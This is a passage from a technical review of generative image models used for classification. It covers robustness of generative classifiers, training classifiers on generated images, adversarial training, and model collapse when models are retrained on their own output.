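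Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested this on five benchmarks. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, so a classifier can score well in training by recognising the background. The important measure is therefore accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land. The other benchmarks cover hair colour in celebrity photographs (CelebA), tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17), satellite images from later years (FMoW) and toxic online comments (CivilComments). For CivilComments, the paper uses a text model that predicts one word fragment at a time, not a diffusion model. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

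| Benchmark | Ordinary, after shift | Best non-generative, after shift | Generative, after shift | Ordinary, no shift | Generative, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 | 88.8 | 96.8 |
| CelebA | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 92.4 | 91.2 |
| Camelyon17 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 | 95.2 | 98.3 |
| FMoW | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 | 51.1 | 62.8 |
| CivilComments | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 90.6 | 79.8 |

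The generative classifiers were the most accurate after every shift, but the size of the gain varied. On CelebA, they led the best alternative by half a point, which is too small to mean much. On CivilComments, the gain came with a loss of about 11 points on ordinary data. Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch and tuned it without examples from the shifted data. These are sensible rules for a fair test, but the results do not show how generative classifiers compare with classifiers pretrained on large image collections.

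Network size is unlikely to explain the generative classifiers' advantage. The image generators had 395 million parameters and the smallest ordinary classifier had 26 million, but enlarging the ordinary classifiers did not help. On CivilComments, Li and colleagues also trained the same network both ways, and its worst-group accuracy was 35.7% as an ordinary classifier and 61.4% as a generative one.

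They argue that an ordinary classifier stops learning from most examples once a shortcut gives the right answer. A generative model has to account for the whole image, so it keeps learning about the bird as well as the background. In the CivilComments experiment, the ordinary model's gradient on common examples quickly fell towards zero, while the generative model's did not.

A simplified problem shows the limits of this explanation. One feature always indicated the class, with a little noise, and a second feature, the shortcut, agreed with the class 90% of the time. With as few as 16 examples, a simple generative classifier gave the shortcut almost no weight, while logistic regression needed thousands of examples to do the same. But when the standard deviation of the reliable feature rose from 0.15 to 0.6, logistic regression did better than the generative classifier both with and without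 the shift.

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation. With 62 labels and 100 draws of noise, one prediction takes 6,200 runs of the network, while an ordinary classifier needs one. Li and colleagues call the current amount of computation impractically high. Ordinary GANs cannot be used like this. VAEs could use the ELBO in the same way, but Li and colleagues did not test them.

### Why robust models can still lack variety

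A generative classifier only has to rank the labels for an image it is given, so it can classify correctly even when it badly underweights a mode. Suppose that class A is an equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), and class B is N(10, 1). If a model of class A gives the mode at −3 a weight of 0.1% instead of 50%, it generates samples from that mode 500 times too rarely. A classifier using the same model still assigns a point at −3 to class A by a margin of about 78 nats, because the underweighting lowers the log-likelihood there by only about 6 nats.

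Guidance makes a diffusion model's samples less diverse, but it isn't used when the model classifies images. The same network can therefore classify unusual images correctly while almost never generating them. Similarly, a model used as a prior for image reconstruction can produce images it would rarely generate from noise alone, because the scanner's measurements guide it towards them.

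## Training classifiers on generated images

A generative model can also help with classification indirectly, by producing training images for an ordinary classifier. If that classifier does much worse on real photographs than one trained on real photographs, the generated images lack something useful. For example, if the generator shows dogs only from the front, the classifier can't learn what a dog looks like from behind.

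*Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019) made this test into a standard measure, the classification accuracy score (CAS). Ravuri and Vinyals replaced each of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images with a generated image of the same class, then trained ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on the generated images. The score is the share of ImageNet's 50,000 real validation images that the classifier labels correctly.

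### Reading the accuracy gap

A classifier trained on generated images may have low accuracy because the images lack variety, have odd textures, or don't match their labels. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these causes.

Missing variety also lowers the score only where it affects the boundary between classes. Suppose class A is an equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), and the generator produces only the mode at 3. If the other class is N(10, 1), the ideal classifier for the generated data has its boundary at 6.5 and still labels the missing mode correctly. If the other class is N(−10, 1), the boundary is at −3.5, and the classifier mislabels about 31% of the missing mode.

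A flawed generator can also score highly. One that only reproduces its training images scores exactly as well as the real data. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a generator could also mix good images with noise unlike any photograph, because the noise need not change how the classifier labels real images. Accuracy depends only on the classifier's first choice, so a correct label with 51% confidence counts as much as one with 100%. The test also cannot detect whether a generator neglects whole classes when no class is specified, because the researchers decide how many images of each class to request.

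### From BigGAN to diffusion

The table shows scores for ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, except in the last row, where the generator made larger images. The diffusion results are from *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues, 2023), which takes the score for CDM, an earlier diffusion model, from the CDM paper.

| Training images | Accuracy on real photographs |
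|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.09% |
| BigGAN-deep (GAN) | 42.65% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 54.83% |
| CDM (diffusion) | 63.02% |
| Fine-tuned Imagen (diffusion) | 64.96% |
| Fine-tuned Imagen, 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | 69.24% |

A classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's images was 12 percentage points more accurate on real photographs than one trained on BigGAN-deep's, although VQ-VAE-2 had a far worse FID (38.05 against 11.78). The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognised no real photographs in four classes, including balloons and spatulas, while the one trained on VQ-VAE-2's images recognised at least one in every class.

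Ravuri and Vinyals also varied BigGAN-deep's truncation threshold:

| Threshold | Accuracy on real photographs | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.1% | 20.8 | 339 |
| 1 | 15.7% | 14.4 | 316 |
| 2 | 39.1% | 7.4 | 215 |
| 3 | 42.7% | 11.8 | 109 |
| 4 | 41.0% | 28.7 | 50 |

At the tightest truncation threshold, the images have a higher Inception Score than real photographs, but a classifier trained on them is right only 5% of the time. A gap of 30 points remains even at the best setting, so truncation is not the main reason for BigGAN-deep's low classification accuracy.

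VQ-VAE-2's 18-point gap has two sources. Ravuri and Vinyals trained a classifier on real photographs that the autoencoder had encoded and decoded, and it reached 69.90% accuracy. The autoencoder therefore accounts for about 3 of the 18 points, and the separate model that generates the codes accounts for the other 15.

The ranking of model families does not hold on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained on images from BigGAN reached 71.9% accuracy, and those trained on images from an older conditional GAN reached 76.4%. Training on images from PixelCNN, a likelihood model that generates one pixel at a time, gave 64.0%, and training on real images gave 92.6%.

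CDM narrowed the ImageNet gap to 10 points, which is consistent with the broad coverage expected of diffusion models in theory. Azizi and colleagues narrowed it further by fine-tuning Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, on ImageNet. Imagen had already been trained on a much broader collection of images, so its lead over CDM may come partly from the extra data. Generating larger images raised accuracy by another 4 points, even though the images were shrunk to the usual size for the classifier. Azizi and colleagues suggest that the larger images capture more useful structure, but leave the question open.

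Azizi and colleagues varied the guidance weight γ in Imagen's first stage and got the best CAS and FID at γ = 1.25, which is close to no guidance. When Imagen was not fine-tuned, a classifier trained on images generated from short class names performed very poorly. Azizi and colleagues suggest this was because the default guidance was strong and some class names can refer to several different things.

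### Text-to-image models without fine-tuning

Most users do not fine-tune a generator. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, asked whether unmodified text-to-image models could make up for weaker training images by producing more of them. They used Stable Diffusion, Imagen and Muse, a model that generates discrete codes, and fitted this law to the classifier's loss on real images:

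loss ∝ (number of training images)^(−k)

A larger k means extra images help more. If k were 0.3, doubling the training set would cut the loss by 19%. The law held for up to about 4 million generated images, beyond which the classifier was probably too small to benefit fully.

With default prompts and guidance, Fan and colleagues got an almost flat scaling curve. Results improved when they lowered the guidance and added captions of real ImageNet photographs to the class names in the prompts, both of which made the images more varied. But even images from their best setting scaled significantly worse than real data.

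Fan and colleagues' class-by-class results complicate the idea that CAS measures lost diversity. Classes whose generated images were easy to recognise had a higher k, while variety within a class had almost no effect on k. They conclude that the main problem was the generators' inability to draw certain things correctly. They also say that measuring diversity within single classes may be noisy, so this result does not rule out a loss of variety.

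A text-to-image model has usually trained on far more images than the classifier's own dataset contains. Comparing generated images only with that dataset therefore leaves out the option of training the classifier directly on the generator's training images. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024), Geng, Hsieh and colleagues compared images from Stable Diffusion with relevant real images retrieved from the model's training data. The real images consistently produced better classifiers.

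Comparing generated images with real ones retrieved from the generator's training set is a stricter test of whether generation adds anything. Geng and colleagues accept that generated images remain useful when the training set is private or too large to download. They also suggest generating combinations of objects that the training set lacks, which retrieval could not supply.

### Newer generators, worse classifiers

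In February 2026, Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that newer text-to-image models produce worse training data than older ones, even though the models have improved greatly since Stable Diffusion 1.5 appeared in 2022. They tested thirteen open models released between 2022 and 2025. For each model, they generated 100,000 images, 500 for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using a guidance scale of 2. Most models took 50 steps, and the distilled "turbo" versions took four. They then trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each set.

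The table shows results for prompts that contained only the class name. The last column gives each classifier's accuracy on new images from the generator that produced its training images.

| Training images | Year | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
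| SDXL-Turbo | 2023 | 10.3% | 99.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 2024 | 15.0% | 97.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The oldest model produced the best classifiers and one of the newest produced the worst, although Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than the older SDXL. Models that followed prompts more accurately on the GenEval benchmark generally produced worse classifiers.

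The same pattern appeared in other tasks. In object detection, average precision was 20.2 with real data, 11.9 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.1 with Qwen-Image. In segmentation, where a network outlines each object, the average overlap with the correct outlines was 75.2% with real data, 49.3% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 12.6% with Qwen-Image.

Poor classifier training cannot explain these results, because most of the classifiers labelled their own generator's images almost perfectly. Wrong or unrecognisable objects also seem to be a minor cause, since classifiers trained on real photographs labelled the generated images comparatively well when Adamkiewicz and colleagues reversed the test. The results would make sense if the generators produced a narrow range of typical images, because each image would be easy to recognise but together they would give a classifier too little to learn from.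 Fan and colleagues' explanation, that generators draw some things incorrectly, may fit the older models better.

Many of the weaker generators fit this account. Their images had high density and low coverage, meaning they clustered around a limited range of photographs. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored low on both, which suggests a shift in style instead. SDXL, for example, tends to produce art-like images when the prompt doesn't specify a style. Many of the newer models' pictures show a clear, centred object against a plain or blurred background.

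Adamkiewicz and colleagues then replaced the class names with detailed captions that a language model had written for the real training photographs. Accuracy and coverage rose, especially for the models that had done worst. In another test, they used only 100 captions per class and generated five images from each. This change hurt models that depended on captions, including Qwen-Image, more than the others. Much of the variety in these models' images therefore came from the captions rather than from the random starting noise.

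Captions did little to improve the texture of the generated images. To separate texture from overall shape, the researchers trained one classifier on depth maps, which keep shapes but remove colour and texture, and another that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels. The gap between real and generated data was much smaller for depth maps than for patches. Filtering the images similarly showed that the generated data preserved broad shapes and shading much better than fine detail.

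Judging by the earlier reconstruction test, the autoencoder accounts for only two or three points of the loss on full images, while the total losses for the generators in this test range from 27 to 63 points.

The exact figures may not apply more widely. A class name is an unusually vague prompt, and some names are ambiguous. One of the 200 classes is "crane", meaning the machine, but a generator could reasonably draw the bird. The captions avoid this problem but give the generator information from real photographs that a user without a dataset would not have. A guidance scale of 2 also may not affect every model equally, particularly FLUX.1-dev, which already imitates guided output. Tuning the scale separately for each model might have changed the ranking. The test also excluded closed models and any model released after August 2025.

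The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of any one change between generations, because training data, reward tuning and architecture all differ. Distillation is easier to assess because each distilled model can be compared with the model it was distilled from. All three distilled models did worse. SDXL fell from 30.5% to 10.3%, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 28.2% to 15.0%, and FLUX.1 from 19.3% to 16.1%.

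### Adding generated images to real ones

Generated images can be useful as an addition to real photographs even if they are a poor replacement for them. Suppose that 1% of the real images show a dog from behind and the generator never produces this view. A classifier trained only on generated images gets no examples of it. A classifier trained on all the real images plus an equal number of generated ones still gets every real example of the view, but these make up only 0.5% of the training set. With nine generated images for every real one, the share falls to 0.1%, so the generator's errors begin to outweigh the real data.

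Azizi and colleagues found such a limit on ImageNet. They added different numbers of Imagen's largest images to 1.2 million photographs and trained a ResNet-50 on each mixture:

| Total training images | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million (real only) | 76.39% | – |
| 2.4 million | 78.12% | +1.73 |
| 4.8 million | 76.75% | +0.36 |
| 6.0 million | 76.34% | −0.05 |
| 12.0 million | 73.70% | −2.69 |

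At 64 × 64 pixels, accuracy kept rising as the training set grew to 12 million images. Azizi and colleagues think generated images can help more at this size because small images carry less information. Adding as many generated images as real ones also raised the accuracy of eleven other classifiers by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

The generated images that work best when added to real photographs are not always those that work best alone. Ravuri and Vinyals found that adding BigGAN-deep's images to ImageNet usually reduced a classifier's accuracy, but images sampled with heavy truncation raised top-5 accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. Because the photographs already supplied variety, the fidelity of the generated images mattered more than their diversity.

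Variety becomes more valuable as generators improve. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, divided each real class into typical images, which were the nearest neighbour of at least one other image in the class, and atypical images, which were not. Generated images resembled the typical group more closely.

Liu and colleagues therefore matched generated images to both groups and scored each one by

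α · diversity + (1 − α) · fidelity

A generated image has higher fidelity when it is more similar to a real image, and higher diversity when it differs from that real image in a direction away from the most typical images. The method selects images using both measures, with α as the weight on diversity. Tests on CIFAR-10 used a pool of a million generated images from each of three generators. For StyleGAN2, the weakest generator, the best α was close to 0, so fidelity mattered most. For the diffusion models EDM and EDM2, some weight on diversity helped, and the best α rose as the number of selected images grew.

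They also added images from EDM2 to ImageNet's real photographs. ViT-B/16 in the table is a transformer-based classifier.

| Generated images added | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.22% | 69.27% |
| 3 million, chosen at random | 73.54% | 72.13% |
| 3 million, chosen by CLIP score | 70.88% | 70.98% |
| 3 million, chosen for fidelity and diversity | 74.02% | 73.33% |

Choosing images by how well they match their class name did worse than choosing at random, probably because it favours the most typical pictures. Much of the large gain that Liu and colleagues report for ViT-B/16 may depend on a weak starting point. Azizi and colleagues trained a classifier of the same design to 81.79% accuracy on real photographs alone, and adding generated images raised this by only about one point.

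The benefit is clearest when real images are scarce. Fan and colleagues trained CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, on up to 371 million image–caption pairs. They then averaged its accuracy over 15 classification datasets:

| Captions | Generated images only | Real images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.9% | 9.9% | 16.5% |
| 16 million | 33.9% | 49.8% | 51.9% |
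| 371 million | 48.8% | 65.7% | 66.1% |

By the same reasoning, a generator could help with a rare class if it learned about that class from other data. But more generated images cannot help if the generator draws the class incorrectly, as Fan and colleagues found for the classes that improved least.

### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Adversarial training finds the small change to each image that most increases the classifier's loss, then trains the classifier on the altered image. On CIFAR-10, each pixel value can usually change by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range. Classifiers trained this way tend to overfit, so their accuracy on adversarial test images drops while the training loss keeps falling.

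Generated images help considerably here. The table shows results that Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) collected or measured in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. The last column is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

| Data and classifier | Generated images | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | None | 84.6% | 55.3% |
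| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.9% | 49.4% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.4% | 54.3% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | None | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.7% | 54.9% |

The first CIFAR-10 row uses a different network, and the run with 20 million images also trained for three times as many epochs as the run with 1 million. The ImageNet rows are a fairer comparison because each pair uses the same network. Generated images did not improve accuracy against every attack. When the attack was limited in the total size of its change to the image, instead of the change to each pixel, the accuracy of ViT-B/16 fell from 53.3% to 50.8% with generated images.

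The CIFAR-10 generator had trained only on CIFAR-10, so it could not have added information from other photographs. It gave the classifier many more points at which to learn to resist small changes. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, a 2021 forerunner of this work, describes generated samples as filling in the space between real images and reports that they raised robustness well above the previous best results.

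Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), fitted a single Gaussian to the CIFAR-10 images of each class. Adding random draws from these Gaussians to the training set improved accuracy under adversarial attack, even though the draws were of low quality and did not look real. A generator's success in adversarial training is therefore weak evidence that it covers the data well.

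### Test images from a different distribution

Generated images can also help when the test images differ from the real training set. Fan and colleagues tested their ImageNet classifiers on sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet objects. Classifiers trained on enough images from Muse did better than those trained on ImageNet's photographs. For Stable Diffusion, using 80 standard prompt templates improved these results further, although the templates worked less well on ordinary photographs. Several templates specify drawings, cartoons or sketches, so the generated training set was probably closer to the test images than ImageNet was.

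How much the generated images help then depends on which ones the classifier trains on. In *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, Du, Zhao and Li (2026) trained classifiers on roughly equal numbers of real and generated images and tested them under four kinds of shift, including the Waterbirds backgrounds described earlier. They trained a small network to weight each training image, using validation images from the same distribution as the test images.

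In Du and colleagues' experiment, weighting the mixture raised average accuracy from 68.3% to 73.8%, and accuracy on Waterbirds from 70.1% to 81.8%. Filtering by CLIP score made almost no difference. The validation images matter a great deal, because with only five per class, the average gain on three of the benchmarks was 3.7 points. The experiment did not include a classifier trained without generated images, so it measures the effect of weighting the mixture, not of adding generated images.

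## Repeated training on generated data

When each generator in a chain trains on images from the previous one, its output also lacks whatever the earlier ones left out. If each generator keeps 95% of the variety in its training data, the loss at each step is barely noticeable, but only about 60% of the original variety remains after ten steps.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this decline model collapse. Early on, the models lose the tails of the distribution, where the rare events are. Later they converge on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. Model collapse happens over generations and can start from a model whose own output looks fine, whereas mode collapse is a fault in a single model. Model collapse can also make the output more spread out. In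 *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), diffusion models repeatedly trained on 10% fresh data and 90% generated data produced samples that spread further and further apart.

### One Gaussian refitted to its own samples

The simplest case has no neural network. Draw n samples from N(0, 1), fit a Gaussian to them, draw n samples from the fitted Gaussian, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean. It is slightly too small on average, because the sample mean lies closer to the samples than the true mean does. Each generation therefore shrinks the expected variance by a factor of 1 − 1/n:

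expected variance after k generations = (1 − 1/n)^k

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias but doesn't prevent the collapse. Each generation then multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. A 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99% of the original variance, so the variance shrinks in a typical run. The average variance stays at its starting value because the variance grows enormously in a few runs. The table compares both divisors for n = 100, using the median to represent a typical run.

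| Generations | Maximum likelihood, average | Maximum likelihood, typical | Unbiased, average | Unbiased, typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.00004 | 1 | 0.006 |

*Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) likewise reports that biased estimates speed up the collapse and that removing the bias slows it.

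With large samples, the variance shrinks very slowly. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the number of generations before it vanishes grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per generation. With 70,000 samples, the expected variance under maximum likelihood takes about 48,500 generations to halve.

Rare kinds of data disappear much sooner. Suppose a model copies the frequency of every dog breed in its training set exactly, so that the only errors come from random sampling. By the formulas of Suresh and colleagues, a breed with ten photographs in a large dataset has roughly an 82% chance of surviving ten generations and an 18% chance of surviving 100. A breed with one photograph has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations. Once a breed is gone, no later generation can recover it from generated data alone.

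### GANs, diffusion models and VAEs

Trained networks deteriorate far faster than the Gaussian. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained StyleGAN2 on 70,000 real faces at 128 × 128 pixels, then trained each new StyleGAN2 from scratch on 70,000 faces generated by the one before. FID rose within five generations, and both precision and recall fell. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the first model's faces grew stronger with every generation, possibly because of the network's architecture.

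The damage after five generations is greater than sampling error in estimating a single variance could cause, because a distribution of faces is much harder to estimate and the network adds its own errors.

Alemohammad and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a DDPM, on 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, again replacing all the data at each generation. Precision and recall fell too. By the tenth generation the digits were illegible, and the ten digit classes had started to merge into one cluster, even though the model received the label of each digit it was to generate. In a longer run with WGAN-GP on MNIST, quality and diversity kept falling for 100 generations.

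Shumailov and colleagues ran a similar loop with a VAE on MNIST and kept none of the original data. By generation 20, its images looked like a mixture of all the digits. The first model's encoder mapped images from later generations closer and closer to the centre of the latent distribution, so the tails had disappeared. One would expect this if each decoder averages images that the previous decoder had already averaged.

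These experiments show that all three families can deteriorate, but not which one deteriorates fastest, because faces are much harder to generate than digits and the VAE test used example images and latent codes instead of precision and recall.

### Selecting for quality

People rarely publish a random sample of a model's output. They use guidance or truncation, and they discard pictures they don't like. Alemohammad and colleagues repeated their fully generated loops with StyleGAN2 truncated to ψ = 0.7 and the DDPM guided at γ = 2. Precision was higher than without these settings, but recall fell faster, and FID still rose.

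Even weak guidance had a large cumulative effect. At γ = 1.25, the digits remained realistic after ten generations, but the output had contracted around a single set of ten digits, and recall was zero.

In the Gaussian example, suppose a curator discards the 10% of samples furthest from the mean before each refit. Each round cuts the variance to 62% of its previous value, so only 9% is left after five rounds, and a larger sample does not help. Quality lasts longer than diversity because the mean takes a random step each generation, and the size of that step is proportional to the current spread. As the spread shrinks, the mean soon stops moving, and the samples stay close to typical real data.

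Selection by people should have the same effect when they prefer typical images, although Alemohammad and colleagues did not test human curators. The review *When AI Eats Itself* (2024) also reports that diversity falls when only high-quality images go into the next round. But selection can help if it brings in outside information. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) cites work in which an external verifier prevented the decline by checking the generated data.

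### When the first model is already too narrow

Sampling noise and selection are not the only ways to lose variance. In *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion*, Cui, Pehlevan and Lu (2025) analyse a diffusion model simple enough for them to calculate the distribution it generates. They use "mode collapse" for a loss of variance within the modes. Their denoising network is

prediction = b · x + w · σ(wᵀx)

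Here x is the noised image and σ is a nonlinear function, not a noise level. This version leaves out scaling constants and the time input. The first term is a skip connection that multiplies the whole image by a single trained number b. A larger b makes the generated distribution wider. The second term passes the image through a few hidden units, which can learn structure in only a few directions.

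The same multiplier, b, applies to every direction. In the example, the network trains on an equal average of image and noise. For a direction with variance v, the best multiplier without any hidden units is 2v/(v + 1). After long training, b settles at the value this formula gives for the average variance over all directions. Images vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most. If two directions out of 100 have variance 10 and the other 98 have variance 0.01, b ends up at about 0.35, but the best value for the two high-variance directions is about 1.8. The hidden units make up for only part of the difference.

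Cui and colleagues trained this model on a Gaussian with the same covariance as the handwritten sevens in MNIST. Its output had clearly less variance than the target. They then trained an identical model on this output, and the second model's output had even less variance and no meaningful structure. This connects the two kinds of collapse, since the narrow output of one model becomes the training data of the next.

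Some mismatches don't compound like this. A single Gaussian fitted to two modes loses them in the first fit, but with unlimited samples, refitting it to its own output changes nothing. The network in the solvable model can't reproduce even its own output, so it loses variance again when retrained on that output. Cui and colleagues suggest fixing b at a sufficiently large value instead of training it. Their example has only two hidden units and two generations, so it explains a mechanism but can't be used to predict how quickly a large image model would deteriorate.

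### Adding to the real data instead of replacing it

The loops described so far discard the real data after the first generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with accumulation, which keeps the real data and adds each generation's output to it. They proved that the two methods lead to different test errors in linear regression when each model after the first learns from labels that earlier models predicted, with new noise added. The table gives the test error as a multiple of the first model's error. In the middle column, each new dataset is entirely generated but as large as the accumulated one.

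| Models trained | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

When data accumulate, the batch added at generation i makes up only 1/i of the training set, so its noise contributes 1/i² to the squared error. These contributions never add up to more than π²/6, or about 1.64. In the middle column, the error still grows without limit, so a larger dataset alone is not enough. For a simple diffusion network, *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024) finds that fully generated datasets would have to grow with the fourth power of the generation number to control the error, which means about 10,000 times as much data by the tenth generation.

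Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar contrast in trained models. They trained a diffusion model on 40,000 molecular shapes for eight rounds. Replacing the earlier data with generated data raised the test loss sharply in the first round on generated data and only slightly afterwards, while adding generated data to the earlier data kept the loss roughly constant. With a VAE trained on celebrity faces, replacement eventually reduced the output to a single mode. Accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses and accessories disappeared.

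Alemohammad and colleagues had also tried something close to accumulation. They trained each StyleGAN2 on all 70,000 real faces plus the output of every earlier model, so real faces made up one sixth of the sixth model's training set. FID, precision and recall still got worse, though more slowly than without real data.

This seems to contradict the claim that accumulation avoids model collapse, but much of the disagreement is about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if the error stays bounded, while Alemohammad and colleagues ask whether the distance from the real data grows. In the regression example, the error under accumulation rises by 49% over the first six models before it levels off, so six generations of StyleGAN2 are too few to show whether its decline would have stopped. A bounded average error also does not guarantee that glasses will keep appearing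 in the generated images. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* distinguishes mitigating the decline, where later models level off below the first one's performance, from preventing it, where they do at least as well as the first.

Adding fresh real data in each round of training can help more than reusing a fixed set. Alemohammad and colleagues trained each DDPM on 2,000 new real digits and 2,000 generated ones, and FID settled at a level that did not depend on how much data the first model was trained on. In simulations with Gaussians, a moderate amount of generated data improved the result because it carried information from real samples that later models no longer had. When they biased the sampling towards quality, too much generated data made the result worse, and a stronger bias lowered the amount that was safe to add.

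### Which loop is realistic?

Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that accumulation describes the internet better than replacement, since old photographs remain available when new generated images appear. *When AI Eats Itself* agrees that training loops using only generated data are not typical in practice. *Context Collapse* (2026) relays a similar objection that many predictions of catastrophe depend on unrealistic training setups. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), a 2025 analysis by Kazdan and colleagues supports the long-run stability of accumulation, whereas replacement inevitably reduces variance.

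*Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse* (2023), however, found that text-to-image models produced highly distorted pictures after retraining on even small amounts of their own output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also warns that a small share of generated data can cause collapse, and stresses that every round of training needs enough real data.

Recent theoretical work considers training sets in which real and generated samples are not labelled. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies mixtures of fresh and generated data, and shows that one of the four sources of error in its analysis is enough on its own to make the models drift away from the real distribution. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title for a Gaussian repeatedly refitted to all the data so far. The two results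 are compatible because a Gaussian fitted to Gaussian data has no architectural mismatch and no diffusion sampling errors.

Generated images are already in training data. Alemohammad and colleagues found images from StyleGAN and DALL-E in LAION-5B, a web dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Accumulation describes such a dataset better, because the real photographs are still in it. But the accumulation experiments added unselected samples, while people tend to post the images they like best. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left human filtering for future work, so their bound is weak evidence about a web filled with guided and hand-picked images.
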